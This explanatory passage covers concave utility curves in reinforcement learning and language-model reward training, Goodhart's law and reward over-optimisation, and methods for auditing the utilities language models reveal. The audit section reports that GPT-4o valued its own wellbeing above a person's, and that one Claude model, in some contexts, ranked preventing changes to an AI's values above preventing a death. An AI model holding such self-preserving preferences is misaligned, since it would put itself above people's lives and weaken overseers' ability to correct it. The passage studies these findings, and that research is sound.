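For larger problems, engineers often use policy-gradient methods, which estimate how small changes to a policy affect its score. If the curve applies to averages, each objective's weight in the next update is the slope of the curve at its current average, so the program in effect recalculates its trade-off rate after every update. For example, if the average is 9 for time and 1 for safety, the square-root slopes are 1/6 and 1/2, so safety gets three times the weight of time in the next update.

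The program has to estimate the averages from a limited number of runs, which biases the slopes. Suppose an objective's true average is 4, where the square-root slope is 0.25. If the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 7, it is right on average, but the slopes at those two values are 0.50 and 0.19. They average 0.34, so the program gives the objective 38% too much weight on average.

*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that earlier policy-gradient methods need large batches of runs to control this bias. These methods need about 10,000 times as many runs to make the remaining error ten times smaller. Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that their own method needs about 100 times as many, the same rate as ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method usually uses a small batch, occasionally uses a much larger one, and corrects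 the bias by comparing estimates from batches of different sizes. If the curves are smooth enough, a simple average over each batch reaches the same rate. Power curves meet this condition only if every average stays above some positive minimum, because the slope of a square root, for example, becomes infinite at zero.

Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, consider environments with too many situations to list one by one. Their utility is a concave function of how often the program takes each action in each situation. They describe situations by a smaller set of known features and reuse records from earlier policies, which lets them reach the same rate as Ganesh and Aggarwal, apart from an error that depends on the kinds of policy the program can learn.

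A city might not want a program to experiment on real roads. *AETDICE*, the method with a curve in both places, instead learns from a fixed set of past records and penalises policies that stray too far from them. Earlier methods for fixed records could handle weighted sums and curves on averages, but not curves on each outcome.

These methods assume that the designer has chosen the right curve. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a program against the worst case in a set of possible utility functions. Their algorithm alternates between finding the utility function under which the current policy scores worst and improving the policy under that function. A second version handles sets where the first might cycle without settling. They prove that both versions converge to a policy that small changes can't improve, though it may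 not be the best overall. The results of their experiments, including one on language model safety, were consistent with the convergence proofs.

This approach still depends on which curves the designer puts in the set. The earlier options A (most time saved, most injuries), B, and C (no injuries) show this when the weights are equal. If α can be 0.5 or 1 and β can be 1 or 2, the worst scores are 0.35 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.20 for C, so the program chooses A, the most dangerous option. If β can also be 0.5, the worst scores are 0.16, 0.05 and 0.20, so it chooses C. A designer who expects worst-case training to favour safety should check the result against examples like these.

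### Curved rewards in language-model training

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model has the same logit form as the survey models, so the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

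Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that these rewards shouldn't serve directly as utilities. Suppose two answers would beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. People would hardly notice the difference, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. But with a penalty strength of 1, training on the raw reward makes the second answer ten times as likely relative to the first. They propose a curve instead:

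u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the answer's reward and r_ref is the reference answer's reward. With this curve, the same training makes the second answer only 1.01 times as likely relative to the first. The curve is almost straight far below the reference and almost flat far above it, so most of the incentive is to improve poor answers.

The reference is necessary because the comparisons show only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would fit the data equally well but move those answers to a flatter part of the curve. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of rewards for the model's own answers to a prompt.

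The curve also changes how objectives combine. Suppose an answer starts at the reference level for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a change raises its helpfulness by 4 and lowers its harmlessness by 4. The linear sum is unchanged. The log-sigmoid sum falls from −1.39 to −4.04:

ln σ(0) + ln σ(0) = −0.69 − 0.69 = −1.39

ln σ(4) + ln σ(−4) = −0.02 − 4.02 = −4.04

If people judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently once they have seen the answer, these sums are logarithms of the probability that the answer is good in both respects. That probability falls from 25% to 1.8%. The trade-off rate rises from one unit of helpfulness per unit of harmlessness to about 55.

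Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on public data about helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate evaluator model compared its outputs with those from before this training. At every penalty strength tested, the curved sum improved both qualities together more than the raw sum did. The raw sum usually made one of them worse, and its results deteriorated as the model moved further from the original. This is good evidence that the curve reduced over-optimisation in that setting. But one of the paper's evaluators was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward model, so it may have missed some of the same flaws.

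A language model that writes one answer avoids most of the problem with step-by-step rewards, because the curve can apply to the whole answer. An agent that takes many actions and receives a reward for each would face the problem.

### Prospect theory as a training objective

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), uses a curve modelled on prospect theory. It needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, so nobody has to compare pairs. Let r be the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give an answer than the original model was. Let z₀ be a reference point, the average distance the model has moved from the original. Training then minimises these losses:

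good answer: λ_D · (1 − σ(c · (r − z₀)))

bad answer: λ_U · σ(c · (r − z₀))

The constant c sets how sharply the curve bends. The sigmoid σ is concave above the reference point and convex below it, like Kahneman and Tversky's curve. Making λ_U larger than λ_D gives bad answers more weight, as in loss aversion. *SLIME* (2026) notes that the two weights also let KTO handle data with far fewer good examples than bad ones.

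In the original experiments, KTO matched or outperformed methods that learn from pairs. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extended the approach to diffusion models, which generate images, and reported that KTO tolerates noisy labels. The sigmoid's shape may partly explain this tolerance. The curve is almost flat far from the reference point, so a wrong label has little effect on training if it strongly contradicts what the model has already learned. *MR-Align* (2025) used KTO in training reasoning models to be more factual.

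These results don't support using the same curve to weigh benefits against harms. KTO applies its curve to changes in the model's probabilities, and people's interests enter only through the labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that such objectives work partly because they reflect human biases, but also conclude that no single objective is best in every setting. Whether a trained model's own choices follow any particular curve is a separate question.

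The two language-model curves, the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid, also penalize serious failures very differently. If a designer added sigmoids of helpfulness and harmlessness, raising helpfulness from 0 to 4 while lowering harmlessness from 0 to −4 would leave the sum at exactly 1, because σ(4) + σ(−4) equals σ(0) + σ(0). A further fall in harmlessness from −4 to −8 would lower the sum by only 0.02, compared with 4.0 under the log-sigmoid.

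### When the objective itself is wrong

Designers often maximise a proxy, a measure that is easier to score than what they care about. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* tested this in many environments and found that optimising an imperfect reward beyond some point often lowers performance on the true objective. The paper proposes stopping before performance starts to fall. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth sees harmful proxies as a problem for applying decision theory at all, since people routinely use simple measures such as test scores in place of complex values such as education.

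Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that part of the problem with Goodharting comes from treating values as linear when they have diminishing returns. In his example, a robot spends each turn in either a left or a right square. It thinks there is a 50.1% chance that only turns on the left have value and a 49.9% chance that only turns on the right do. With linear rewards, it goes left and stays there. But if each further turn in a square is worth slightly less than the one before, and the robot discounts the future, it keeps returning to both squares forever. With the slowly falling rewards he uses, this holds as long as the robot gives both possibilities a nonzero probability.

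How much protection this gives depends on the curve. Suppose the speed-limit program assigns a 90% probability to residents caring only about time and 10% to their caring only about safety, and has 100 hours of effort to divide. Under the same rule as for road repair and crossing patrols, a program with linear utility devotes all 100 hours to the time objective. With square-root utility, it devotes 1.2 hours to safety, which yields 11% of the safety utility that all 100 hours would. With logarithmic utility, it devotes 10 hours to safety. A mildly concave curve therefore does little for an objective that the designer wrongly considers unlikely.

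Armstrong gives three other conditions for not worrying too much about Goodhart's law. The program should weigh all the possible objectives by their probabilities instead of maximising only the most likely one. The true objective has to be among them, and it must not get a lower probability just because it is complicated. Finally, the designer should put the objectives on comparable scales, or the program will concentrate on whichever is easiest to increase. He thinks the second condition is the hardest to guarantee. If the score leaves out injuries, the program will ignore them whatever curve it uses for time saved.

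The robot's choice also depends on which compromises are available. Armstrong adds squares that partly satisfy both objectives, giving 0.7 for one and 0.5 for the other. The robot then stays in one of these squares even with linear rewards, because the expected reward is about 0.60 a turn instead of 0.50. If helping one objective damages the other, the robot may choose a square that gives 1.5 for one and −0.1 for the other.

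A commenter on Armstrong's essay objected that the exact shape of diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that the wrong shape could bring back a milder version of the problem. If the program averages over several possible curves, the ones that flatten most slowly could dominate the average. Armstrong suggested rescaling them. Rohin Shah, another commenter, pointed out that the argument assumes the program can't learn more about the true objective. If it can, he thinks committing to a proxy is almost always worse than gathering information.

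With a single objective, flattening may not restrain the program at all, because it doesn't change how the program ranks outcomes that are certain. Vamplew and colleagues therefore suggest a curve that falls after a target amount ω:

u = −|ω − total reward|

Flattening works in Wang and colleagues' method because the penalty for moving away from the original model outweighs further reward once that reward is worth little. An engineer who curves the reward for time saved should therefore make sure the score also contains something that can outweigh a small further saving, such as injuries or the cost of changing the signs.

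## Measuring the curves a language model already shows

Suppose the city gives the speed-limit decision to a language model, which receives the forecasts as text and picks an option. Nobody has chosen an α or a β for the model, but its choices still trade hours against injuries at some rate. An auditor can question the model much as the analyst questioned the transport director. The model can answer thousands of questions, though its answers may change with the text around each one.

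### From forced choices to exchange rates

The best-known audit of this kind is *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 study of 23 models by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. They gave each model two short descriptions, such as saving a child from a terminal illness and receiving a coffee mug, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked every question ten times in each order, so a model that always picks the first option chooses each outcome 50% of the time, as if it were indifferent.

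They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². For each answer, the language model in effect draws a utility for both options and picks the higher one. The probability that it chooses x over y is

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This does the same job as the logit in the population surveys, but it allows the noise to differ between outcomes. With 500 outcomes there are almost 125,000 possible pairs. The procedure asks about 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs whose utilities seem close and on outcomes it has rarely asked about. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of choices between pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random.

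Exchange rates require a second fit. For each good, such as lives saved in one country, Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of several quantities N and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The slope a sets how fast utility rises with the quantity, and b is the utility of a single unit. They report that this curve often fits very well, though a co-author later explained online that they had left out the cases where it didn't. The exchange rate is the quantity of one good that has the same utility as a given quantity of another.

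By this method, GPT-4o treated roughly 10 lives in the United States as equal to one in Japan. It valued lives in Pakistan more than lives in China, and both more than lives in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers add that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

### What a logarithmic curve implies

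On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 to 2 lives saved adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Both steps add a · ln 2, or about 0.69a. The second life saved adds nearly 700 times as much as the 1,001st.

To compare two goods X and Y, set their utilities equal. N units of X then match M units of Y, where

M = e^((b_X − b_Y)/a_Y) · N^(a_X/a_Y)

There is a single exchange rate only if the two slopes are equal, which makes M proportional to N. The table uses a slope of 1 for X and 0.8 for Y, with the same b for both.

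| Units of X | Matching units of Y | Y per unit of X | Extra Y to match one more unit of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 18 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 316 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 5,623 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

An audit that used quantities around 10 would find that the model values X 1.8 times as much as Y, while one that used quantities around 1,000 would find 5.6 times. The direction of the preference can also change with quantity. If b is 0.5 lower for X than for Y, one unit of X is worth about half a unit of Y, but 100 units of X are worth 169 units of Y. A headline figure such as ten American lives for one Japanese life should therefore be reported with the two slopes, or at least with the quantities it refers to.

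A large exchange rate can also come from a weak preference. Suppose the rate between two groups is 10 to 1 and every σ is 0.5. If both slopes are 1, the model chooses to save the favoured group more than 99.9% of the time when the numbers are equal. If both slopes are 0.1, it does so only 63% of the time. The rate is still 10 to 1 because the flatter curves make the model respond so little to numbers that it takes a tenfold difference to offset even a slight preference. An auditor should report how often the model picks each group at equal numbers as well as the exchange rate.

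### Where the bend comes from

Exchange rates depend only on which outcomes the model treats as equally good, but the curvature of a utility function depends on the distances between utilities. Forced choices between guaranteed outcomes reveal these distances only through how inconsistently the model chooses. If the model chooses x over y 99% of the time, the Thurstonian fit places their utilities far apart, while 55% places them close together.

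The logarithmic shape could also come from the model's errors rather than from how it values lives. A model might value each additional life equally but misjudge the value of each option by a random percentage every time it answers. Taking logarithms keeps the values in the same order and turns the percentage errors into errors that are typically the same size at every value. The model would therefore give the same pattern of answers as one with a logarithmic curve and errors that don't grow with the value. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the general point that, when outcomes are certain, utilities are unique only up to a transformation that preserves their order.

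If every good has the same slope, an analyst can redraw all the logarithmic curves as straight lines without changing any predicted answer. If the slopes differ, no redrawing makes all the curves straight. From these choices alone, the analyst can therefore establish that utility flattens faster for Y than for X, but not that it flattens for either.

The logarithm may also be wrong at large numbers. With a slope of 1 and a σ of 0.5, it predicts that the model would choose to save 1,001 people over 1,000 only slightly more than half the time. That would be an extreme version of people's insensitivity to large death tolls. But a model that can compare two numbers would probably choose the larger one almost every time.

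Gambles can show whether a model's utility curve for lives saved is concave. An auditor can offer the model a choice between saving 200 lives for certain and an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of lives saved takes the 200, because it values the gamble the same as saving 100 lives for certain. An agent with a straight curve takes the gamble, which saves 505 lives on average. Mazeika and colleagues found that in more capable models, a lottery's utility came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This supports treating the utilities as more than a ranking, but an auditor would still have to test gambles over lives before calling a model's curve for lives concave.

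### Reasoning, news and context

The original exchange rates come from models that had to answer with a single letter. A co-author wrote in an online discussion that letting the models reason first brought the rates much closer to 1. He compared the two results to fast and slow thinking in people, and agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. A city would presumably let a model reason before it set speed limits, so the rates from one-letter answers may be a poor guide to the limits it would choose.

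A critic in the same discussion questioned what the answers measure. The model is asked which state of the world it prefers, so its answer can depend on what else each option implies. If doctors save an American from malaria, then an American has caught malaria, which is rare and could mean an outbreak. A model could therefore rank that outcome below the same outcome in Nigeria while valuing the two lives equally. The co-author replied that the team had meant to compare states of the world, and that the utilities had changed little when the team specified that the people would otherwise die. But an auditor of a decision-making system needs to know whom the model would choose to save, and its ranking of states of the world may not show that.

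Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they measured stayed similar when they translated or rephrased the questions, relabelled the options, or put unrelated software logs in front. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They told each of five models that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or gave it only the question, and let it reason before choosing. Each model compared every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times in each of the five contexts.

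The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the changes were larger for human lives, animals and the model's own preservation than for world events. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, but in the news, Reddit and bare-question contexts it did so for none of them.

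Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much the ratio between two outcomes' utilities varied between contexts. They set the utility of "no change" to zero, calculated the ratio in each of the five contexts, and divided the largest by the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the result averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 for the smallest Llama to 3.68 for Claude. For human lives against large sums of money, it was about 1.9.

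Dividing the largest of five values by the smallest exaggerates the usual difference between contexts. The typical shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55, and sampling noise alone would push this ratio above 1. Trhlik and colleagues found that context mattered far more than paraphrasing or random sampling, but they made that comparison on rankings of countries.

A ratio of utilities also differs from the number of lives that match one life. Suppose M units of a good have a utility of 1 + 0.5 ln(M), and a change of context raises the utility of saving one life from 2 to 3. The life's utility relative to one unit of the good rises by a factor of 1.5, but the number of units that match the life rises from 7.4 to 55. On a logarithmic curve, a modest shift in utility can therefore change the exchange rate by much more than a factor of 2.47.

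### Ratings alone and ratings together

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a model's curvature depends on the question. Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50, and fitted power curves to the ratings. When nine models rated each amount in a separate prompt, their exponents were all between 0.01 and 0.37. The usual estimate for people, which comes from choices, is 0.88.

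With an exponent that low, a curve is almost a step function. The largest amount in the experiment was 60 times the smallest, but an exponent of 0.18 makes its rating only 2.1 times as high, and an exponent of 0.03 makes it only 13% higher.

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts with their earlier ratings in view, and then rated all the amounts in a single prompt. Marks and Vollberg repeated the experiment with stock prices that rose or fell by 0.2% to 12%. The table gives the range of exponents for these two models.

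| Task | Each outcome alone | Earlier ratings in view | All outcomes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning or losing money | 0.16–0.20 | 0.34–0.56 | 0.87–0.98 |
| Stock prices | 0.26–0.43 | 0.52–0.68 | 0.98–0.99 |

The curves for the same two models went from nearly a step to nearly a straight line. A model shown only one amount has no information about whether £5 is large or small for this experiment, while a model shown the whole list can spread its ratings across the scale. Rating everything at once also changes the format of the answer, which might straighten the ratings. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the middle column the models still rated one outcome at a time. The runs averaged in that column varied a lot, though, with some close to linear and others close to a step.

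Eight of the nine models gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses when they rated each amount alone, the reverse of human loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. A base model, with no training as an assistant, showed the same asymmetry in an earlier dataset. The asymmetry largely disappeared when the two focal models rated all the amounts together, and for Kimi it reversed slightly in the money task.

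Marks and Vollberg then had the nine models choose between a sure amount and a 50/50 gamble. Five of them, including GPT-5-nano and Kimi, took the gamble on at least 94% of trials when its average was higher than the sure amount and on at most 10% when it was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed this pattern less closely. GPT-4o-mini took more than half of the gambles with a lower average, while Llama 4 Maverick seldom gambled in either case. When the gamble's average equaled the sure amount, most models took the sure amount.

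Such choices don't fit the isolated ratings. An agent with an exponent of 0.18 that maximised expected utility would value an even chance of £10 or nothing at 21 pence. Models that took nearly every gamble with a higher average payoff clearly weren't using that curve. Marks and Vollberg tested this by building a choice model from each model's own ratings, but these choice models didn't reliably explain choices better than utilities based on money.

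So one researcher could report that GPT-5-nano's utility for money is sharply curved and another that it is almost straight, and both could have sound data. Researchers who report a model's curvature should state whether the answers were ratings or choices, and what else the model could see when it gave them. Choices are more relevant evidence for a system that will choose between options. However, these choices involved at most £12, which is too small a range to show much curvature, so they can't be used to predict how the same models would treat deaths.

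### Fitting curves to gambles and prices

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many families of utility function to choices that six small models made between pairs of lotteries. The best family predicted 94% of new choices for one instruction-tuned Llama model, but only 60% for a reasoning model built on Llama. The best-fitting curves were often not concave. Despite these differences, all six models had scored in the same "average" category on a risk questionnaire.

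They warn that researchers should check how well a curve predicts a model's choices before interpreting its shape. Researchers also need to compare the curve's accuracy with a baseline. If a model takes the safer lottery 80% of the time, a rule that always predicts the safer lottery is right 80% of the time without any curve.

Prices show trade-offs more directly. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six models, all now old, to decide for a user whether to accept money for an inconvenience. They varied the payment and defined a model's price as the amount it accepted half the time. The price for an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

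Small changes in the prompt changed these prices a lot. Writing the request in the first person cut GPT-4o's price from €5.32 to €2.49 and raised DeepSeek V3's from €1.82 to €4.41. Llama 3.3's price was €0.96 in English and more than €1,000 in Chinese. Asking for reasoning first lowered Mixtral's price from €7.95 to €0.55.

Some answers don't look like points on a smooth curve. Llama's minimum was €0.96 for a one-hour wait and about €1 for waits of up to five hours, which looks more like a threshold at one euro than a price per minute. Several models turned down money for waiting zero minutes, and some suddenly became less likely to accept at exactly €10 or €100. Fitting a smooth curve to such answers would hide the features that matter most to the user.

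### Testing whether any utility function fits

An auditor can check whether a model's answers are consistent without assuming a shape for the utility curve. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six recent models a description of a user's preferences, then asked for the most the user would pay for an item and for the price change that would make two offers equally attractive. Suppose a user would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $380, and up to $460 for one that costs $420. The second flight is the better deal by $20, so the model's answer to the second question should be that this flight's price could rise by $20.

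Ford and colleagues allowed each item any dollar value and looked for the values that best fitted all the answers. No model passed this test, and the remaining error was 1.6–6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments and 18.9–44.9% for hotels. In 2–13% of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

Because the values were free to vary, a better formula for the curve couldn't have removed these errors. But the test assumes that a dollar is worth the same at every price, and it doesn't measure which answers are closer to what the user wants. An error of 45% is too large to support any claim about a bend in the curve, though an error of a few per cent may be tolerable for choosing a flight.

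Ford and colleagues also split four simple changes into smaller steps and added up the answers. The totals were further from the direct answer with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. An auditor who builds a curve from many small steps should therefore check it against a few large ones.

### Preferences that don't act as incentives

Even a consistent set of choices may not predict what a model does in other settings. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured seven models' preferences among outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the work won a competition. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

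The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices. But the models' work for a highly ranked outcome was better than their work for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). A direct appeal for effort raised quality in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to improve. Offering to fund something harmful lowered the quality of their work.

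This is good evidence against treating a fitted utility as a general motive, but writing quality is only one kind of behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. A model that sets speed limits is also choosing between outcomes, so its measured preferences could matter there even if they don't improve its essays.

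### A protocol for an auditor

For the speed-limit model, an auditor could proceed as follows.

1. Use the prompt, language and reasoning settings that the city will use. Ask the model what to do, and avoid asking which news it would prefer.
2. Offer every pair of options in both orders. Include easy checks, such as 20 injuries against 21 with the same time saved.
3. At 5, 20 and 60 injuries, vary the hours saved until the model accepts one more injury half the time. Report all three trade-off rates, with the share of inconsistent answers.
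4. Measure the bend with gambles over the same range, using at least two probabilities in case the model distorts them.
5. Fit a straight line as well as curved families, and compare their predictions on new choices with a simple rule such as "always take the safer option".
6. Repeat the main questions in several contexts, and compare direct answers with sums of smaller steps. Report the range of results.
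7. Give the model complete, realistic forecasts and check whether the fitted curve predicts the limits it sets. If it doesn't, report the choices themselves and don't publish a curve.
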